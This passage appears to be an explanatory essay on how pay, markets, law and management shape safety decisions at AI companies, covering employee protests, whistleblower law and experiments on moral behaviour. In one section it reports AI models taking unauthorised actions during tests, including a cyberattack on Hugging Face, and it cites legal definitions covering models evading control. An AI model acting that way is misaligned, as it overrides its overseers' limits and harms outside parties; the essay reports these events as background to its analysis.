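About 47% of respondents said they had considered or protected data privacy, but only 14% had tried to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Product managers can often protect privacy without asking anyone, while more demanding testing needs staff, tools and time. Respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to do demanding work, such as audits, but were not clearly more likely to protect privacy.

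The paper also states that company policies on generative AI make this kind of adversarial testing up to 14 times more likely, but that figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 5% of people did such testing without a policy, multiplying their odds by 14.4 would raise the share to about 43%, nearly nine times as many. Companies that write policies may also have been more careful to begin with, so the survey can't show how much the policies themselves achieved.

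Earlier studies portrayed product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is safe to ship. The product managers in this study mostly thought they were upholding standards set by people above them. One trusted that colleagues had already approved the tools he was using. If engineers rely on the product manager, and the product manager relies on senior management, a problem can go unaddressed because everyone expects someone else to deal with it.

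Most respondents worked for ordinary businesses, including manufacturers and retailers, so the results may not apply to frontier AI companies. The answers were also self-reported, and people may exaggerate how responsible they are. Google funded the research.

### What the public gets to read

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities published the papers between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 were about safety or reliability, with 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

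The companies' safety research increasingly focused on testing models and making them behave as intended before release. Only 4% of their generative AI papers covered high-risk subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. After dividing credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues counted six company papers on behavioural risks, such as chatbots that flatter or persuade people. None dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

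A company has a reason not to publish evidence that its product is addictive. But the universities, which had no chatbots to sell, devoted only 6% of their papers to the same high-risk subjects. They may have avoided these subjects because the companies hold most of the data on how people use chatbots. Still, the small gap between the companies and the universities is weak evidence that commercial pressure explains the companies' choices. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general, 16% compared with 12%.

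Accuracy was an exception. Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to errors and made-up facts as universities did, which makes commercial sense because customers want correct answers. Strauss and colleagues blame researchers' beliefs as well as money. They say an ideology focused on the risk of human extinction leads researchers to study the model itself rather than what happens when people use it.

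The counts are rough. The researchers sorted papers using keywords and an AI model, and they didn't collect papers from Meta's website. Their totals vary from table to table. More importantly, they could count only published work, and a company may study a risk without publishing its work. They noticed that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which may be partly because the company wanted to keep results from competitors.

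Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who studied the ethics of AI at Google, helped write a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their environmental cost and their tendency to repeat social biases. In 2020, a manager told the Google researchers to retract the paper or take their names off it, as *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) recounts. Gebru asked for an explanation and said she would resign at a later date if she didn't get one. Google refused to give one and accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says that Google fired her.

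Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, gave a different account in an email to staff. He wrote that the paper had reached internal reviewers a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks. He also said it ignored relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google respected her decision to leave.

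Feldman and colleagues present the case as a conflict between profit and responsible AI. Google did have a commercial interest in language models, but poor scholarship and a missed deadline would also be reasons to hold back a paper, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most. Both sides agree that management made the decision, but managers couldn't suppress the paper because some of its authors worked elsewhere. It came out in 2021, listing Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google had by then fired her too, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security rules.

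### The case for letting managers decide

If ten teams each ask for a fifth of a company's computers, someone has to refuse half of what they ask for. OpenAI's leaders have declared a "code red" several times, telling employees to drop less important tasks. Chen said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that they do this to focus effort on one topic. The latest was a response to a strong model from Google, but leaders could need the same authority in a safety emergency.

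Managers can also stop a reckless researcher. Suppose any of 20 researchers could release a dangerous model alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If a single manager with the same judgement decided instead, the chance would be 5%, although a manager whose bonus depends on the launch may have worse judgement.

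Researchers could instead have the power to block a release but not to make one. If any one of the 20 could block it, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, they would block about 64% of safe releases. Requiring three objections would cut that to about 8%. But these figures assume the researchers make mistakes independently. If a company has hired mostly people who don't worry about catastrophe, they may all miss the same danger, and it could be hard to find three who object.

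## Can employees change what their company builds?

A researcher who can't block a release can still complain about it, or quit. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which also covers customers and citizens. He argued that each affects the other. Managers take a complaint more seriously if they think the person might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most often go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. (This is also one way that selective hiring and quitting can leave a company with unworried staff.)

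Hirschman described a trap for people who stay to prevent something worse. Suppose an official thinks her department is doing harm and would do more without her. The more harm it does, the more important it seems that she stays, so she never finds enough reason to leave. A worried researcher at an AI company could reason the same way for years.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of this in early 2018. In April, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 eventually signed, and roughly a dozen resigned.

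The staff had some leverage because they could easily find other jobs, and Google needed to keep hiring people like them. The contract was also small. Early reports valued it at $9 million or more, while Google's parent company had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017. Emails that reporters obtained suggested it might grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been a tiny share of Google's business.

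In June 2018, Google said it would not renew its Project Maven contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons, but it did not agree to stay out of all military work. Project Maven continued with other contractors, so the employees had more effect on Google than on the use of AI in war.

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should cooperate on national security. They may have believed this, but Google also had more military business to gain by then. Either way, the employees had won a policy that executives could delete. Google had also become more willing to punish protest. In April 2024, it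 fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's employees had far more leverage in November 2023, and they used it to get Altman reinstated as chief executive. On 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to everyone who wanted to leave.

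The board had residual control, so it formally had the final say. But OpenAI didn't own what its employees knew, and Microsoft already supplied its computers and had a licence to much of its technology. The staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft, leaving the board with almost no employees. Altman returned after five days, as the staff had demanded, and he still runs OpenAI. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

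Employees also had money at stake, because they had been waiting to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back. A signatory could therefore have been protecting a large payout. But many employees liked Altman or feared for the company, and the board had barely explained its decision. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, said in 2024 that staff had heard they must choose between Altman's immediate return and the company's destruction, and that some feared he would retaliate against them.

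The signatures don't show which of these motives employees had, partly because colleagues could see who signed. Once 500 colleagues have signed, refusing may be riskier than signing. In the earlier example, the ten engineers complied because of what they expected their colleagues to do. The same kind of expectation can also produce a nearly unanimous revolt.

A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the letter should not be read as a vote against safety. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that employees with more power would make a company more cautious, since employees with shares may want the same things as investors.

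### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

OpenAI had also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, wouldn't sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

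Someone who quits normally gives up influence inside the company but can speak more freely outside it. Under these terms, OpenAI's former staff had to give up money they had already earned to have that freedom.

The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from their promises. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the retreat to media coverage, since the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. The concession was also easy to make, because OpenAI didn't have to delay a product or give up any revenue. The change appears to have lasted, and California has since banned some contracts of this kind.

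In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from raising their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal activity, and most of what worried the employees was legal.

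### A letter across companies

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

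Google's staff in 2018 could ask only Google to change. The letter had signatories at competing companies, so it could address the race between those companies, which executives often give as the reason they can't slow down alone. It also showed worried employees that many others shared their concerns. But asking for the tools to slow down is much milder than refusing to work until the companies slow down.

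OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training afterwards, and Nolan presents this as partly a response to the growing concern. The companies also had another strong reason to pause, because they were investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter may have made the pauses longer or easier to justify, but they might have happened without it. The pauses didn't stop the development of stronger models. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

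### Coxon's resignation

Coxon first responded to his worries about OpenAI by moving to Anthropic. He joined in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Four months later, on 8 September, he quit Anthropic too and announced that he was leaving the industry.

He left and also spoke out in a public post. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his appeal to other researchers to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it would all happen anyway.

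Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had over 115 million views by the next day. Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic then publicly supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, two explanations that people often treat as rivals.

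Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he predicted that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead. If he's right, changing employees' beliefs about rivals could matter as much as changing the company's earnings.

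Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). Altman also said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) links the delay to Coxon's post but acknowledges that OpenAI may have planned it anyway. The second explanation looks more likely, because Nolan reported the day after the post that OpenAI's timetable had already slipped towards 2027.

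The effect of one resignation is hard to isolate. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon's post, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people since July. Anthropic's planned share sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion. By then, Coxon was asking the company to refuse to let AI systems build their own successors, which he told AFP it planned to start doing as early as 2027. In the same interview, carried by The Standard, he said that only political action would slow the companies down.

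### How shares raise the price of dissent

Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $2.4 million that vest over four years. The first eighth vests after six months, and the rest vests in equal monthly amounts. If she wants to resign in protest after four months, staying two more would bring her $300,000 in shares on top of her salary. Each month after that would bring another $50,000.

If the company's value triples, those figures become $900,000 and $150,000. Dissent therefore costs employees the most when the company is doing best, which may be when it has its most powerful models. Even if the engineer has not become greedier, she might delay her protest until spring.

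Coxon was in almost exactly this position. Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, and he left two months before his would have. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Other researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years before leaving, and Mills presumes their shares had vested.

That pattern doesn't necessarily mean shares kept employees quiet. Unvested shares tend to discourage employees from leaving, but money from shares they have already sold can make protest easier, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can live without a salary.

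Former employees who still hold shares could lose much of their value if their warnings lead to strict regulation. Coxon kept his OpenAI stake, which could be worth a lot of money if the company goes public in 2027. In November, he called the stake "blood money" but said he was keeping it because he liked money. After people mocked him, he promised to donate its whole value to AI safety organisations. This removes his personal financial incentive, though the organisations he chooses will receive more if OpenAI does well.

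### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees of frontier AI companies a right to report dangers, including ones that may not break any law. According to FindLaw (2026), the right belongs to "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to judge or deal with the risk of what the law calls critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model escaping control and killing or injuring someone.

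A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. Other employees are protected when they report a suspected violation of the law. Such violations now include breaches of SB 53, such as a large company making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

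Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and show the reports to directors every quarter.

Proving that a firing was retaliation is difficult because the company can usually give another reason for it. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

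SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it protects. They need to show only that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report.

But a warning about child safety might not count under the part of the law that covers dangers that don't break the law. The danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate incidents might not meet this definition.

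The junior researcher in the invented case would also find it hard to decide whether to report. The founder thinks the flaw the researcher found could cause $50 billion in damage, which is well above the legal threshold. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial before anyone knew how the model would behave with customers. LawAI worries that such uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

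SB 53 does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but that legislators removed them. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. Employees can also sue, though lawyers disagree about what they could win. LawAI expects them to be entitled to damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages.

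A successful report may also change nothing, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the company hasn't broken a law. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that the burden of warning anyone falls on individual employees, since companies don't have to report the specifics of a catastrophic risk before it causes harm.

SB 53 would have given the protesters described above little protection. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, which would probably rule out a complaint about Project Maven. Coxon, who trained models, may not have been a covered employee, and he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. He also took his concerns to the public, while SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company.

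Some other laws go further. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors and covers reports of dangers that are legal, and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to send her office confidential complaints. Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections.

In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

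Anthropic has circulated a federal bill that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would protect whistleblowers but override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting. Employees could therefore end up better or worse off, depending on which state rules remain in force.

### "If I leave, someone worse takes my place"

An employee who can afford to resign and has legal protection may still think resigning would be pointless or harmful. If someone less careful would take her job, she might do more good by staying. This argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if she refused. Thompson objected that this excuse would clear everyone of blame, but the employee may care more about what happens than about blame.

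The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such arguments in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry again.

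Glover replied that a tiny contribution to a harm still counts as a fraction of it. Each bandit takes a hundredth of each of 100 lunches, which adds up to one lunch, the same amount he took in the first week. By the same reasoning, an engineer who does a thousandth of the work on a dangerous model can't treat her share of the harm as zero.

The example is a weaker reply to someone who says she is replaceable. If another bandit would take the beans in her place, the villagers would be just as hungry without her. Glover accepted that a person who judges acts by their results has to take this into account. But he thought people were too quick to assume that their choice made no difference, and that they overlooked side effects, such as the example they set for others. He had little sympathy for refusing to take part merely to stay morally pure.

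Whether a replacement would really do the same work depends on how scarce the skill is. Suppose an engineer's work for a year adds 100 units of expected harm by bringing a dangerous model closer, while her carefulness prevents 20. If she stays, the net harm is 80. Her replacement wouldn't prevent any harm but might get less done. Let *r* be the share of her work that the company can replace during the year. If she leaves, the harm is 100*r*, so leaving is better when

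100*r* < 80

which is to say when *r* is below 0.8.

If her skill is common, the company might fill the job in two weeks with someone 99% as productive. Then *r* is 50/52 × 0.99, or about 0.95, and her departure raises the harm from 80 to 95. If her skill is scarce, the company might need six months to find someone 80% as productive. Then *r* is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and her departure cuts the harm from 80 to 40.

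Now compare her with a safety researcher whose work prevents 50 units of harm and causes none:

| | Easy to replace (*r* = 0.95) | Hard to replace (*r* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer leaves | Harm rises by 15 | Harm falls by 40 |
| Safety researcher leaves | Harm rises by 2.5 | Harm rises by 30 |

The harder these employees are to replace, the more it matters that the engineer leaves and the safety researcher stays. The result also depends on whether the engineer really prevents 20 units. If her managers ignore her warnings, she prevents none, and leaving is better whenever the company can't fully replace her. An employee who stays to be a good influence therefore needs some evidence that she can change what the company does.

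Much of the current dispute over working at frontier AI companies is about whether employees can change what their company builds. People in favour of taking such jobs say that safety researchers need the companies' models and computers, and that someone less worried about the dangers may take the job if they refuse it. Opponents reply that the company will probably use safety research to build more powerful products, and that critics inside the company end up ignored or gradually adopt their colleagues' views. They also doubt that employees can stay on and raise the alarm at the crucial moment, because a junior employee may not learn the important facts, and managers will keep a known whistleblower away from sensitive work.

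Both camps can overestimate how easily a company can replace an employee. A company that offers someone a job has usually judged them better than the next candidate, and very high pay suggests that it can't easily find more people. Coxon and Hubinger had similar fears but made different decisions, and both could have been right given the numbers in the table. Hubinger, who runs safety research, stayed, while Coxon left his job working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

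Where the replacement comes from also matters. If Anthropic fills Coxon's job with a researcher from OpenAI, Anthropic may lose little, but OpenAI then has a vacancy. The industry remains one researcher short until somebody new learns the skill. Somebody who wants to slow the whole industry should therefore use a lower *r* than somebody who wants to slow one company.

Leaving in a group lowers *r* further. The company in the earlier example could replace three of its ten engineers without missing its release date. The first three to go might each have an *r* close to 1, but the company couldn't replace a fourth in time. OpenAI's board faced an extreme case in 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave at once.

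## Do money and markets make people accept more harm?

An employee may stay at an AI company for the pay, because she distrusts its rivals, or because she thinks leaving would change nothing. These reasons are hard to separate in a real company, but in an experiment researchers can randomly assign people different incentives and compare how much harm they accept. This is a very small-scale version of the incentive swap in the invented case.

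### Ten euros or a mouse

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2013. They showed people in Bonn a video of mice suffocating in gas, then offered them money to let a mouse die. The mice were real surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, and the researchers bought and looked after the ones that participants saved.

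Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted the mouse's death for €10. Another 72 people haggled in pairs, each with a seller who had charge of a mouse and a buyer. If the two agreed on how to split €20, they kept the money and the mouse died. Otherwise it lived and they got nothing. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 72% of these sellers were willing to give up the mouse, and that the figure was 76% in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. (Both figures count sellers who would take €10 or less.)

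Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. That could happen because two people share the guilt, or because haggling draws attention to the price. If they were right, researchers who would refuse a risk on their own might accept it once their company started dealing with investors and customers. But nearly half of the people who decided alone also took the money, so money could lead many people to accept harm even without haggling.

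### Was it the market?

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that deciding alone in Falk and Szech's experiment was more like taking part in a market than bargaining was. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate takes the prices as given, just as the people who decided alone took the €10 as given. It is much rarer for two people to haggle over a fixed sum that both of them know. On this view, people behaved better in the more market-like situation. The dispute is partly about what "market" means, and an AI company does both things anyway, selling subscriptions at a set price and bargaining with investors.

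Their second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the difference nearly vanishes when you count dead mice instead of willing sellers. When people decided alone, 45.9% of the mice died, compared with 47.7% when pairs bargained. The two measures can differ because a sale needs a willing buyer as well as a willing seller. Sellers were also counted as willing if they went as low as €10 in any one of ten rounds.

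Falk and Szech replied that 47.7% was still too high. They argued that if each person has a 45.9% chance of being willing to accept €10, both members of a pair will be willing only 21.1% of the time (0.459²). Breyer and Weimann answered that a deal doesn't require both people to accept €10, because someone content with €4 can trade with someone who insists on €16. So 21.1% is too low a benchmark, and the number of deaths doesn't clearly show that haggling made people accept more harm.

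They also complained that several things changed at once. The people who haggled had a partner, set their own price and played ten rounds. The researchers paid out only one round, chosen at random, so each deal had only a 10% chance of counting.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) varied the haggling and the number of rounds separately to find out which change mattered. They paired 604 students in Zurich. Each pair could share up to 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. In some sessions the pairs haggled over the money, and in the others one student decided for both. The students knew that taking the money would look bad. Of 62 other students asked how most people would see it, 61 said it would look inappropriate.

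These are the shares willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One student decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two students haggle | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly, but nearly all of the increase came from repetition. Haggling made hardly any difference when the number of rounds was the same (the gap between 69.4% and 74.5% could easily be chance).

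Part of this comes from how both teams counted. They used the lowest price each person accepted in any round, and someone with a 10% chance of giving in each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds. Using each student's median price instead lowers the share in the ten-round sessions to about 57%. That is still well above 41%, so the counting method can't explain the whole difference.

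The share of students taking the money stayed about the same from the first round to the last, so they didn't grow steadily more callous. Among those who decided for both, about 40% named the same price every time, and they were as strict as the students who played once. The rest changed their price between rounds. Judged by their lowest price, 89.5% of them would give up the donation for 10 francs or less, but judged by their highest price, only 42.1% would. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good choice as permission for a bad one. It may also have mattered that nine out of ten rounds had no consequences.

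This wavering matters in a company that has to decide on a release every few months, because its managers may be as scrupulous as anyone on most occasions and still approve a dangerous release in a single lapse.

Bartling and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Bartling, Weber and Yao's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), as evidence that markets can affect morals. In it, firms could sell either a cheap product that harmed an outsider or a harmless one that cost more to make. About 45% of the products sold were harmless, although the standard economic prediction was that only the harmful one would sell. Many people therefore paid to avoid hurting a stranger, but more than half of the trade still did harm. Buyers could see which kind of product they were being offered, whereas someone choosing between two AI models usually can't tell which is more dangerous.

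### Forty-five tests of competition

The result of a single experiment, even a careful one, may depend on details of its design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore had 45 teams design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then ran all of them online, randomly assigning 18,123 people to the designs.

The designs varied. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for 10 pence per correct answer. Those who had to compete also got 70 pence for reporting more than a rival, so they had an extra reason to cheat. In another, people moved sliders on a screen, some of them competing for a £10 prize, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third offered medals instead of money and then let people add to or reduce one another's payments.

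On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was about −0.09 in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had competed would behave worse about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

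An effect of that size could still matter to a company that makes many decisions. If 50 in 100 of its close decisions would be careless without competition, competition would raise that to about 53. That increase is too small to support the claim that competition overwhelms good intentions.

The average is also a poor predictor of the effect in any particular case. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of designs and worsen it by several times the average in some others. Four of the 45 designs gave strong evidence of harm, and one gave strong evidence of improvement. After also accounting for chance, Huber and colleagues calculated that a single experiment of this kind could be expected to find an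 effect between −0.48 and 0.31.

Nobody knows where the race between AI companies would fall in that range. Huber and colleagues checked whether the effect depended on whether winning paid money, whether bad behaviour helped people win, and what kind of behaviour the team measured. Together, these features explained only about 6% of the variation. The average effect may also be slightly overstated, because in a few designs people dropped out of the two groups at different rates. Without those designs, the effect shrinks to about −0.07. The half of the designs that other teams rated best showed no clear effect on average.

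### A board with a deadly drug

Unlike the people described above, the participants in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977) acted on behalf of a company. The management researcher J. Scott Armstrong asked nearly 2,000 people from ten countries to play board members of a drug company. Most were management students, and some were executives on training courses.

Each group had 45 minutes to decide what to do about Panalba, an antibiotic that made the company a lot of money. According to the briefing, it was causing 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, while rival drugs worked as well, cost the same and had no serious side effects. The regulator was about to ban Panalba. The board could recall the drug, wind down its production or promotion, keep selling it until the ban, or keep selling it and use the courts and politicians to stop the ban.

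Out of 57 groups that got no instructions about whom the board served, none recalled the drug and 79% fought the ban. When Armstrong described the case to 71 other people, 97% called fighting the ban irresponsible and only 2% said they would have done it. (The case was real. The company, Upjohn, did fight the ban.)

Armstrong then changed what the board believed its duty was:

| Version | Groups | Fought the ban | Recalled the drug |
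|---|---|---|---|
| No stated duty | 57 | 79% | 0% |
| Duty to shareholders | 41 | 76% | 0% |
| Duty to everyone with a stake in the firm | 57 | 23% | 12% |
| Seats for consumers, employees, suppliers and the community | 59 | 22% | 29% |

Telling groups to maximise profit made no difference, apparently because they already assumed this was their job. Yet when Armstrong asked 268 participants beforehand how they would act as managers, 76% said they would consider all stakeholders, which is not how they acted in the boardroom.

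The last two versions also gave the groups different accounts, showing the losses to customers and employees next to those of shareholders. Armstrong had made the figures up. Recalling the drug would cost shareholders $20 million and everyone else $2 million. Fighting the ban would cost shareholders $4 million and everyone else $34 million. With *k* again as the weight on a dollar of harm to others, fighting is better than recalling when

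4 + 34*k* < 20 + 2*k*

which is to say when *k* is below one half. So a board could care quite a lot about its customers and still fight.

Showing people the fuller accounts without changing their duty didn't help, and if anything those groups did slightly worse. According to Armstrong, changing the duty alone didn't work either. People had to both believe that customers were their responsibility and see what customers would lose.

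This result is hard for both sides of the dispute over profit and intention to explain. No participant earned anything from Panalba, so greed can't explain the 79%. Armstrong also didn't choose kinder people for the versions that led to less harmful decisions. In the third version, the imaginary directors still had their large shareholdings, but the participants had a different idea of what a director is supposed to do. Profit can therefore shape people's decisions because they think pursuing it is part of their job, even when they receive none of it.

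The role-play has weaknesses. No lives were at stake, and people may play a ruthless director because they think the exercise calls for it. The script also favoured the drug. Three of the seven original roles supported it in advance, and the president's sheet mentioned a friendly judge who could delay the ban. The version that created seats for consumers and employees removed some of the drug's supporters, so it changed who was on the board as well as the board's duty. The third version is more convincing because it kept the original roles and still had nearly the same effect on how many groups fought the ban.

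### Letting somebody else do it

A board rarely carries out its own decisions. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people either decided how much money to share with a stranger or hired an agent to decide for them. The strangers received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. An owner can keep hiring the agent who gives least without ever asking for anything selfish, and the agent can feel that he is only doing what the owner wants.

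Delegation doesn't always work like this. In a later experiment that Kujal describes in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, people could choose in each round whether to delegate. They kept the decision nearly half of the time, and those who kept it gave less than agents did. People who want to be selfish may prefer to make the decision themselves, so the harm from delegation depends on who delegates and why.

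In an experiment, Szymczak (2026) tested whether managers who are free to choose will give the owners' money to outsiders. The managers got a flat wage and could give money to a third party or take money from it, and on average they took money. Managers with more generous personalities didn't give more, but the terms of the contract affected what managers did even though nobody could enforce those terms. This fits Armstrong's result better than the idea that a company behaves as well as the people it hires.

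An agent can see that the decision is his, but in a large company many people could stop a release and few think their own objection would be the one to stop it. Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech studied this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some participants decided alone whether to take money in exchange for a mouse's death. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest had chosen, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. Significantly more people took it in the groups.

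If each of the other seven people has a 46% chance of taking the money, as in the original experiment, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. The eighth person's refusal saves mice only in that case, when it saves all eight. Refusing therefore saves about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. A person who would give up €20 to save a mouse should refuse €10 when deciding alone, but should accept it in the group, where a tenth of a mouse is worth only about €2 to them.

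People's beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the difference. The pattern also appeared when the researchers replaced the mice with a donation to charity, and it got stronger when people took part a second time.

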